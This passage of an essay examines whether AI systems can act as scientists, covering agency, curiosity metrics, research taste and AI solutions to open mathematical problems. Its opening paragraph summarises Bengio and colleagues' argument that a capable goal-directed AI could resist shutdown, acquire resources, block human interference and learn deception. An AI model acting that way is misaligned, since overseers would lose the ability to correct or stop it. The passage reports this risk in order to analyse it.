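Some researchers think developers should not give an artificial scientist this kind of agency even if they can. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that a highly capable AI with its own goals could escape human control. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running, gains resources and prevents people from interfering, so an agent might resist being switched off even if it had no ill will. They think training makes this worse because it rewards imperfect measures of what people want and teaches models to imitate people, who sometimes deceive.

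Bengio et al. (2025) divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals that direct behaviour. They argue that dangerous agency needs all three. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals and very little ability to act.

It would have two components. A world model would propose theories of cause and effect and give each one a probability based on the observations so far. An inference machine would then use those theories to answer questions. In simplified form, the probability of an answer Y to a question X, given data D, is

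P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) P(T | D),

where the sum covers all the theories T. The machine would therefore not settle on one theory while others remained plausible. Each question has a single correct probability according to the world model, so a perfectly trained machine would have no freedom to shape its answers to influence people. A real one would only approximate this.

The design would also help with Norelli's complaint that language models accept every training example uncritically. The Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would infer separately whether the sentence is true. If a thousand websites copied the same false baking temperature, it could in principle attribute the agreement to copying.

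An artificial scientist would still need good data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unable to learn about parts of the world without more observations or more informative ones, however much computing power it has. A person or a machine therefore has to choose which experiments to run.

The Scientist AI could provide all the information needed to choose an experiment. For each proposed experiment, a user could ask how likely each result is and how each result would change the probabilities of the theories. A short program could use the answers to calculate each experiment's expected information gain and rank the experiments. The AI would not need goals of its own, and a person could decide whether to run the top-ranked experiment.

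The difficulty comes when a laboratory automates that last step. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn their system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal and telling it what happened after each action. An automated laboratory that always ran the most informative experiment would do this with the goal of reducing uncertainty, so the laboratory as a whole would be an agent even though the predictor was unchanged.

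Such an agent need not be very dangerous. Adam chose and ran its own experiments, but it could only grow yeast. Norelli requires a machine that can decide what to test next, while Bengio and colleagues worry mainly about highly capable systems with lasting goals and wide powers to act. A machine could have enough agency for science within a restricted set of experiments and a fixed budget. These restrictions would limit what it could discover, as they did for Adam, because it could not test ideas that required anything beyond them.

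Seeking information can also be dangerous. The most informative way to learn how easily a virus spreads might be to release it. A formula that scores experiments only by the information they yield would then rank releasing the virus highest, so the laboratory would also need a way to reject harmful experiments. Bengio and colleagues propose using their system for this too, as a guardrail that estimates how badly a proposed action could turn out.

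The alternative is to have a person approve every experiment. A system that needed this approval would be a co-scientist under the strict definition, but the delay might hardly matter in some fields. If an experiment takes 24 hours and approval takes one, research slows down by about 4%. If the experiment is a five-minute computer run, the same approval makes each cycle 13 times as long. Human approval is therefore practical in much of biology and chemistry. The delay matters most in fields such as AI research, where experiments are fast and companies are competing to automate them.

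## Can a machine be curious, and ask questions worth answering?

A laboratory that ranks experiments by expected information gain can only choose between hypotheses it already has, on a question somebody has already asked. Curiosity, the last of Norelli's four requirements, would have to supply the rest. Researchers use the word for three different abilities, which a yeast laboratory like Adam's can illustrate:

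- Novelty seeking means going wherever things are unfamiliar. The laboratory would grow strains that nobody had grown before, whatever they might show.
- Information seeking means finding out what would help answer a given question. The laboratory would run the test most likely to reveal which gene carries the instructions for a certain enzyme.
- Question posing means deciding what is worth finding out. The laboratory might ask why yeast has two enzymes that do the same job, although nobody had told it to.

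*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers have worked mostly on AI agents that answer the questions they are given, and much less on agents that come up with good questions.

### Rewarding an agent for what it cannot predict

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, such as points in a game. When rewards are rare, it has little to learn from. An agent that wanders at random through a maze of nine rooms may never find the one object that earns a point. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, therefore gave their agent an extra reward for reaching scenes it had failed to predict:

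r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖².

Here s′ is the scene that follows the agent's action, φ(s′) is a list of numbers describing it, φ̂(s′) is the agent's prediction of that list, and η sets the size of the reward. As the agent gets better at predicting a place, the reward there shrinks, so the agent gets more reward by moving on. With no other reward, the agent learned to get through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), an agent of this kind got past 11 levels. The method suits such games partly because dying sends the player back to the start, which the agent can already predict.

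Prediction error is a bad guide when something is random. Nobody can predict the static on a television screen or the movement of every leaf in a breeze, so the error stays high and the agent can go on watching indefinitely. Pathak and colleagues dealt with this by changing how the agent describes a scene. A second network learns to infer the agent's action from the scenes before and after it. That task requires only the features that the agent's actions affect, so the description need not include the leaves.

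This remedy fails if the agent can influence the random input. The 2018 study put a television in a maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. The picture now depended partly on what the agent did, and learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached the goal after long training.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains the failure by separating two kinds of uncertainty. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. Prediction error includes both. An older proposal is to reward learning progress, the fall in prediction error over time. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. The figures below are invented to show how rewarding learning progress differs from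 rewarding prediction error.

| What the agent watches | Error at first | Error after practice | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar corridor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A new corridor | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Television static | 8 | 8 | 0 |

An agent that seeks learning progress rather than the largest prediction error will choose a new corridor over television static. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to measure learning progress, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes one. But even a perfect measure wouldn't show whether the agent was learning anything important, since it could make steady progress by memorising the scratches on a wall.

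### Surprise that changes a belief

A scientist has beliefs about hypotheses as well as predictions about scenes, so a measure of surprise can look at either. Krenn and Champion contrast two measures that computer scientists use. Shannon surprisal is −log₂ P(y), where P(y) is the probability the observer gave to the observation y. Bayesian surprise is the size of the change in the observer's beliefs about the hypotheses h:

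Σ P(h | y) log₂ [P(h | y) / P(h)].

Suppose a screen shows one of 256 images at random. Each image has a probability of 1/256, so seeing one carries log₂ 256 = 8 bits of surprisal. But its Bayesian surprise is zero, because seeing the image doesn't change any belief about anything else.

Now suppose a chemist thinks a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true and runs a test that is right 90% of the time. A positive result had a probability of 0.5, which makes its surprisal only 1 bit. But it raises the chemist's belief from 0.5 to 0.9, and the Bayesian surprise is

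0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

Expected information gain is the average of this quantity over the possible results. A scientist can use the average to choose an experiment, then use the quantity itself to judge how much the actual result changed their beliefs.

Bayesian surprise measures how far a belief moved, whether or not it moved towards the truth. If the chemist's instrument is faulty and the hypothesis is false, the misleading result still scores 0.53 bits.

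### Choosing hypotheses by surprise

AutoDiscovery, a system from the research institute Ai2, uses Bayesian surprise to decide what to investigate in a collection of data. The user supplies a dataset but no research question. As Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, describe it, the system repeats this cycle:

1. A language model proposes an experiment and a hypothesis, taking account of earlier results on the same line of inquiry.
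2. The model answers several times, from the hypothesis alone, whether it thinks the hypothesis is true.
3. Other agents write code to test the hypothesis on the data, run it and analyse the output.
4. The model answers the same question again with the results in its prompt.
5. If the estimated belief has crossed 50%, the hypothesis counts as a surprise.

Suppose the model answers "true" eight times out of ten before the test and once out of ten after it. The system starts from an even prior, so its first estimate is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 75%. The second estimate pools both sets of answers, (8 + 1 + 1)/(20 + 2) = 45%, and the hypothesis counts. If the answers had gone from nine out of ten to two out of ten, the estimate would have fallen from 83% to 55%, and the hypothesis would not count. The answers after the test have to favor the new view at least as strongly as the earlier answers favored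 the old one. The score is therefore good at catching reversals, but a result that turns a weak belief into a strong one gets no credit.

The system then uses a tree search, like the ones that game-playing programs use, to choose which line of inquiry to continue. It prefers the branch with the highest value of

(surprises in the branch) / N + C √(2 ln M / N),

where N is the number of visits to the branch, M is the number of visits to its parent and C is a constant. The first term favours branches that have already produced surprises, and the second favours branches the system has hardly explored. So AutoDiscovery combines a reward for changed beliefs with some novelty seeking.

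Agarwal and colleagues tested it on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, using GPT-4o and up to 500 hypotheses per dataset. The method found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods and did best on 17 of the datasets. They also had people with master's degrees or doctorates in science and technology rate hypotheses from four of the datasets, and compared Bayesian surprise with prompting the model for a judgment.

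| What guided the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Asking the model if the result was surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Asking if it was interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Asking if it was useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring the model's beliefs before and after a test predicted human surprise far better than asking the model whether it was surprised. But people found the surprising hypotheses no more interesting or useful than the rest. Agarwal and colleagues think people have no clear shared meaning for "interesting" and "useful". Another explanation may be that a result can be surprising without being interesting, such as a coin landing on its edge.

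A search through 500 hypotheses will also turn up flukes, as repeated analyses of pure noise do. Nobody expected these effects, so a reward for surprise favours them unless the system corrects for the number of tests. In AutoDiscovery's runs, more of the surprises were shifts from belief to disbelief than the reverse, and a weak test that misses a real effect can also produce such a shift.

Students at the University of Washington tried the system on materials science in 2026, and Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* (2026) reports mixed results. One team's analysis suggested that the routine tests engineers use on ageing batteries may speed up the ageing. This was a correlation, but it led to a clear question for a controlled experiment. When another team used 24,000 simulated nuclear-reactor configurations, about half of the system's hypotheses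 were illogical and none was worth pursuing. With real reactor measurements, it produced about 15 possible leads, which the students then had to check for physical plausibility.

### Seeking information on a given question

Once someone has fixed the question, a program can calculate what to ask next. Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Language Model*, applied this to simulated medical diagnosis. Their method, CuriosiTree, has a language model list the likeliest diagnoses with a probability for each. The model then imagines the outcome of each possible step, such as asking the patient a question or ordering a laboratory test, and the program picks the step with the highest value of

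expected information gain − λ × cost.

For example, if λ is 0.01 bits per dollar, a free question expected to yield 0.3 bits scores 0.3, while a $100 scan expected to yield 0.8 bits scores −0.2, so the program asks the question first. It gives a diagnosis once one candidate is probable enough, and gives none if its budget runs out before then.

In the simulation, CuriosiTree was better than the methods Cooper and colleagues compared it with at choosing sequences of steps that led to accurate diagnoses. It worked well only after the researchers corrected one problem. The model generated nearly the same hypothetical answer every time, so they had it generate one for each candidate diagnosis.

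This approach works only if the right answer is among the candidates, or if something at least points towards it. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery in a chain of hypotheses*, Cang (2026) describes a case where nothing did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol had to find an equation for a quantity that depended on two of three inputs. As one of these two inputs increased, the quantity fell smoothly, except for a narrow peak covering 7% of the range. The starting measurements all missed the peak. In each of 12 rounds, the agent proposed equations and chose two new points to measure.

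Random choices would hit the peak region in 82% of trials (1 − 0.93²⁴). Always measuring the middle of the widest gap hit it in all 32 trials. Claude Sonnet 5.5 hit it in 19 trials and GPT-6.1-Sol in one. Claude found the full equation seven times, and GPT-6.1-Sol never did.

The agents' best equations were all smooth curves that agreed across the gap and differed mainly at one end of the range, where they were steep. GPT-6.1-Sol kept measuring there to tell them apart, although the differences were usually smaller than the measurement noise. Choosing measurements by expected information gain would also have neglected the gap, because the expected gain is zero where every hypothesis being considered predicts the same result.

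Claude's wider search had a simpler flaw in that it favored whole numbers. Both agents chose them about four times in five, and Claude found 19 of the 23 peaks that contained a whole number but none of the nine that lay between two whole numbers.

When Claude measured three or more places within a peak, it found the equation in all ten cases. So it could revise a theory well once it had an anomaly to explain. Cang suggests spreading early experiments across the gaps and then concentrating on whatever looks odd. Novelty seeking is useful in science because an unexplored region may hold something that no current hypothesis predicts. It is less clear what share of the experiments should go to it, because every trial in Cang's study contained a hidden peak. Without one, the measurements in the gap would have found only the smooth curve.

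### How good AI's research ideas are

Researchers usually test how well a model poses questions by asking it for research ideas and having experts rate them. Gu and Krenn (2024) did this in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, with a system called SciMuse. They built a network of 123,128 scientific concepts, linking any two that appeared together in the title or abstract of one of 58 million papers. GPT-4 then proposed joint projects for pairs of research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society, based on their recent papers and, in two-thirds of cases, a pair of concepts from the network.

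The 110 leaders who took part rated 4,451 ideas from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting"), and the average was 2.40. The most common rating was 1, but a quarter of the ideas got 4 or 5. Using the network did not raise the ratings. Ideas from concept pairs that a program predicted would attract many citations averaged 2.35, compared with 2.45 for random pairs and 2.41 for ideas based on paper titles alone.

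A low average is hard to interpret without knowing how people would have scored. Gu and Krenn later had seven experienced PhD students write 148 ideas for six of the leaders, who did not know where any idea came from. The students' ideas averaged 2.47, GPT-4's 2.50 and GPT-5.2's 2.58, too close to tell apart. The students had ten minutes per idea and no internet, so the models were compared only with ideas people wrote quickly. Scientists may also be hard to interest in projects they didn't think of themselves.

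Another weakness of such ratings is that the experts judge an idea before anyone has tried it. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), experts on language processing rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, though slightly less feasible. Si, Hashimoto and Yang then had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones for *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). Each researcher received a random idea from their preferred topics, spent about 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored the results from 1 to 10.

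| Average score | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further than those of the human ideas on every measure. They ended up below the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. It is safe to conclude only that the AI ideas lost their early advantage.

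Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards they could see that it barely beat a simple alternative, or that it cost too much to run. Six of the AI ideas also included plans for evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic evaluations instead to save time. One reviewer had found the human evaluation planned for one of these ideas especially exciting. Leaving out all six ideas did not change the result.

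The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, and concerned only new ways of prompting language models, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems would propose in other fields. A more lasting result is that scores before and after the work was done were only weakly related, for human ideas as well as AI ones, so we can't learn which questions were worth asking from ratings of proposals alone.

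### The case that models lack taste

Scientists call the ability to choose good problems "taste". Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that language models lack it and won't gain it through better test scores. In his essay *The Einstein AI model* (2025), he recalls being an excellent student who could predict what examiners would ask, then a mediocre researcher who found it hard to question what the books said. In his view, a great scientist differs in kind from a top student because the scientist asks, as Copernicus did, whether everybody might be wrong.

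Wolf calls the likely result of current trends "a country of yes-men on servers". AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol was brilliant, but it answered a question already defined by the rules of Go. The equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be to invent Go. Fortune (2025) reports that Wolf repeated the comparison in June 2025.

Wolf's claim that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is out of date, because AI's mathematical results of 2026 are new knowledge. But he also predicted that AI would soon find an unusually elegant proof, and said this would still be a good student's answer. People posed the famous problems that AI solved, so the solutions don't refute the essay's main argument.

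*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, from May 2026, gives the McNamara fallacy as its first reason why AI systems could lack taste. This is the habit of measuring what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant. An AI system needs a number to optimize. In the search for solid battery electrolytes, it can look for materials that conduct ions well, because a program can estimate conductivity. Whether a factory could make the material or anyone could recycle it may matter more, but is harder to score. People choose which property the system pursues.

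The paper cites a study of 41.3 million research papers as evidence that this already affects science. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6% where scientists adopted AI. That change is small and concerns people using AI as a tool, but it is still a warning, because if a machine chose its own problems by the same kind of score, nobody would be there to widen the range again.

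The second reason is that post-training teaches models to give answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer familiar ideas. The researchers gave 12 leading models from four developers the text of 102 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, materials science ideas from different developers' models had a similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from a single model. Ten ideas from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and taking the ten ideas from ten different models raised that to only 3.6.

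So asking several AI systems adds much less variety than one might expect. The experiment doesn't show that post-training causes the similarity, because it didn't test the same models before post-training. It also has no human comparison, and ten scientists who had just read the same paper might suggest similar next steps too.

More recent tests compare models' choices with those of researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) collected more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents in four areas of computer science and found that the agents fell well short of human research communities. They could find the directions a community was working on but were worse at turning them into the specific approaches people went on to pursue. Making the group of agents up to 17 times larger did not close the gap. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), eight models often preferred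 different next steps from those a paper's authors recommended, and many of these preferences were stable when the question changed.

If taste means choosing what other researchers choose, as these tests assume, then Wolf's ideal scientist has very little of it, because almost nobody else in 1904 was about to propose special relativity. An idea that other researchers wouldn't choose may be bad or may be better than theirs, and only carrying it out can show which.

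Another sign comes from a METR assessment, cited in *rTaste* (2026), of agents in four leading AI laboratories. It found no evidence that any laboratory had handed its research agenda or budget over to its agents. The reason may be caution as much as the agents' limited ability. *rTaste* also asked models to propose cheap first experiments, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced most of the proposals that were not obvious and went beyond the starting paper. Taste in this limited sense differs between models, and the strongest ones seem to have more of it.

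### Whether taste can be learned

If scientists' interest follows patterns, a machine might learn them. Gu and Krenn tested this on about 3,000 of their rated ideas. When GPT-4o compared an idea that a leader had rated 4 or 5 with a lower-rated one, it ranked the higher-rated idea first 67% of the time (guessing would give 50%). A small neural network given only data about the concepts, not the text of the idea, did so 63% of the time. Nearly half of the network's top five choices interested the leaders, compared with about a quarter of all the ideas. The signal is weak, but it could save scientists from reading many uninteresting suggestions.

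*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model to judge papers using a much larger record of human judgement, the citations that papers receive. The model could also assess papers from later years and from fields it had not trained on. A second model, trained with the first model's scores as its reward, proposed ideas with higher predicted impact than other strong models did.

But citations are themselves a measure that is easy to collect, and a machine that learned taste from them might repeat the McNamara fallacy by learning to recognise what is popular. In SciMuse, ideas about heavily cited concepts interested the leaders less, even though the program predicted that these ideas would have more impact. Training on reviews would bring in other considerations, and *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* recommends making more reviews of research proposals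 public for this purpose. People would have to write those reviews, since language models' reviews give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty, as *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) notes.

A machine could not learn from human judgements what all the judges had missed. But Wolf's standard may be too high to define a scientist. Wolf counts only one or two real paradigm shifts a year, so nearly all working scientists also fail to meet that standard.

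Many scientists work on questions that someone else gave them. Supervisors hand topics to students, and companies and funding bodies set priorities. Tycho Brahe gave Kepler the orbit of Mars to work on, and that work led to Kepler's first two laws of planetary motion. Amayuelas and colleagues count an agent as curious if it designs hypotheses and experiments within a field that people chose for it. Choosing the field is a further stage, which they call open-ended curiosity.

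This reply counters the claim that a scientist must invent every question from nothing, but Kepler still had to ask many questions that Brahe never set. The best circular orbit he could find missed some of Brahe's observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. Instead of blaming the observations, Kepler asked whether the orbit was a circle at all. A machine given a broad topic needs the same ability to turn an anomaly into a new question, and this is a more realistic test of curiosity than inventing Go.

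### Whether curiosity has to be felt

Krenn and Champion call curiosity an epistemic emotion, along with surprise, interest and wonder. They ask whether a machine without a biological body could have something that serves the same function as these emotions do in scientists. They raise the same question about other motives, including competition with rivals and the knowledge that life is short.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* defines curiosity entirely by function. A curious agent must:

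- predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions;
- improve those predictions from what it observes;
- choose actions because they should improve the predictions;
- keep the improvement after the text it came from has left the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

To be curious in the open-ended sense, a machine must also choose what to investigate. CuriosiTree nearly meets the first three conditions, but it starts afresh with each patient. AutoDiscovery also chooses its own hypotheses, but a person selects the data, and the model's prompt includes the line "You are a curious researcher".

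Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language-model agents mostly fail these conditions because their weights don't change, no matter how much they observe. They leave open whether a model can do some of the learning within its context. AutoDiscovery gives some reason to think it can, because GPT-4o's stated beliefs reversed after it read the results of a test, with no change to its weights.

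The function of curiosity, without the feeling, seems to be enough to add to knowledge. A reader can check a proof or repeat an experiment without knowing whether its author enjoyed the work. If a machine kept finding good questions and pursuing them, a lack of feeling would not make its discoveries less valuable, though it would matter to a theory of consciousness.

But feelings help human scientists in several ways, and the reward formulas cover only some of them. Feelings help scientists persist. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study soon gave up their most ambitious goals, while a fascinated scientist might have continued for years. Feelings also draw scientists' attention to what doesn't fit. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes today's models as "largely optimised to predict, not to wonder" and calls for a built-in drive towards anomalies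 and contradictions. Developers could plausibly build in both persistence and attention to anomalies through rewards or rules, for example by requiring an agent to run a stronger test before abandoning an idea.

Feelings also connect research to what people care about, and that connection is harder to replace. A doctor may study a disease because a patient died of it, but no measure of surprise would rank that disease above an equally puzzling pattern of scratches on a wall. A machine without needs of its own can learn from people which problems matter to them, but it then depends on their judgement for that part of its curiosity. It depends on that judgement less in pure mathematics or cosmology, where few questions affect anyone's life and researchers often choose between them by how much a result would explain.

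## Do AI's solutions to famous open problems show that intelligence is enough?

Research in pure mathematics depends little on human needs, and companies' problem-solving systems now make major discoveries in it. OpenAI (2026) reported in May that one of its general-purpose reasoning models, which it had not trained specifically for mathematics, had disproved a conjecture most experts believed, about points in the plane. If making models better at assigned tasks leads to discoveries like this, agency and curiosity may come with intelligence, or science may not need them.

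The strength of this objection depends on how much of each discovery the machine contributed. Each of the six cases below required posing the question, producing the result, checking it and explaining it.

### AlphaFold: prediction without a theory

AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists posed this problem decades ago, and since 1994 they have held a regular contest to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of a laboratory measurement.

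Each AlphaFold prediction lists the positions of a protein's atoms. Other scientists can compare it with an experiment or use it to design a drug, so AlphaFold has added a great deal to shared knowledge. But AlphaFold doesn't provide any principle of folding, so someone who wants the shape of a new protein has to run the program again, just as an OLIVAW user does with a new Othello position. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to two of the people who had chosen the problem and built the system, Hassabis and John Jumper.

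### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A large square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n pairs, because each inner point has four neighbours at that distance. A finer grid with spacing 1/5 gives about 6n pairs, because points three spaces across and four up from each other are also one unit apart (3² + 4² = 5²), so each inner point has 12 points at unit distance. A spacing of 1/65 raises this to 36 points and about 18n pairs.

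Erdős showed that a well-chosen grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The model's construction generalises the grid. Each grid point corresponds to a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Erdős used more and more primes in this number system to create unit steps, while the model kept the primes fixed and used ever larger number systems, which allow many more unit steps.

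OpenAI had given the model a collection of Erdős's problems. The model worked out the mathematics in one attempt, and people improved the write-up with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Nine outside mathematicians then published a shorter proof and comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

Thomas Bloom explains there that people had missed the construction because finding it required a mathematician to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect larger number systems to help, and know the relevant number theory. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right experts could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, but nobody had a reason to bring them together. An article from the Mathematical Association of America similarly credits the AI with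 assuming Erdős was wrong and persisting with known methods.

A second AI system later found the central idea without internet access. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a scaffold around Gemini 3.1 Pro carried partial results and failed attempts through 15 rounds and produced a 22-page draft. This suggests that more than one model could find the idea, although the researchers chose the problem knowing that OpenAI's model had solved it.

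### The Jacobian conjecture

In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked about rules that turn one list of complex numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian conjecture is that if such a rule never sends two nearby points to the same place, it never sends two distant points to the same place either.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on social media, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes. Alpöge had found it using the company's model Claude Fable 5. The rule turns (x, y, z) into (P, Q, R), where:

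- P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The rule sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with school arithmetic. For example, at (1, −3/2, 13/2), R = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. A longer calculation shows that the rule's Jacobian determinant, which describes how the rule stretches small regions, is −2 everywhere. Because the determinant is never zero, the rule sends nearby points to different points.

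In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently checked the counterexample with a proof assistant. They report that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the rule.

The formula is easy to check but hard to understand. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI gave no explanation. They could explain which terms appear in the formula, but not their coefficients. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to cancel, which looks like a miracle.

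Tao then gives an explanation based on multiplying polynomials:

1. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is the product of a linear polynomial and a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which factor is the linear one. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic.
2. If the linear factor's root differs from the quadratic's roots, a small change to the pair can't make the factors trade places. Once the scale of the factors is fixed, nearby pairs therefore give different cubics.
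3. Restricting the cubics in the right way leaves a set of pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. On this set, multiplication is the AI's rule in different coordinates.

Someone who knows this can see without calculation why three points end up in the same place, as de Regt's criterion of understanding requires. Tao still has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why the restriction in step 3 works. He also used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations, so machines helped with the explanation as well as the discovery.

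### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, one of its Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the answer is no, because a smooth outside force can make the speed of a fluid that starts at rest grow without limit in a finite time.

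A flow can reach infinite speed without infinite energy. If a swirl shrinks to half its size in every direction and doubles its speed, its energy halves (2² × (1/2)³ = 1/2). Keeping the force smooth is harder. It is easy to write down a flow that reaches infinite speed and use the equations to calculate the force that would produce it, but that force will usually become infinite too. The agents found a flow in which the huge terms in the equations cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

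OpenAI gave some groups of agents versions of the problem to prove and gave others versions to disprove. About 100 agents then solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. After seeing this, staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex to combine and share the groups' most useful insights. A group of about 10,000 agents found the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting the proof into a form that the proof assistant Lean could check.

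Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but also says that OpenAI's mathematicians directed them. Both descriptions are fair, because the agents found the mathematics while people decided which problem deserved the effort. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company won't claim the prize.

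The dispute is over credit for the idea of using the outside force. Scientific American attributes the idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who saw a possible route in a part of the equations that most experts left out. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took it up with Alpöge about a year before OpenAI's announcement. In August, with help from language models, they solved the Euler problem with an outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports Buckmaster's view that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of this unpublished work.

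OpenAI says it began on September 1 after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It also says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. But OpenAI did not rule out in its announcement that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

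Some evidence supports OpenAI's account. The official problem includes versions with an outside force, so the agents would have come across that route anyway. The agents' Euler solution also needed no outside force, unlike the one Buckmaster and Alpöge had at the time. Even on this account, though, the rumours gave OpenAI's staff a reason to think the problems were within reach, which is valuable to know when choosing where to spend millions of dollars.

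In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that Navier–Stokes flows can also reach infinite speed without any outside force. Tao describes it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

### Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theory describes particles that carry forces, including the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Jaffe and Witten explain in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* that physics needs a quantum theory of fields as well as of particles. Physicists had used Yang–Mills theory for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

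OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof of this in October 2026, for the theory without matter particles. The proof solves half of a Millennium problem. The other half, still open in late November, is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

In November, five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also said that the proof didn't properly credit the human work it relied on.

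### A CRISPR-like enzyme system

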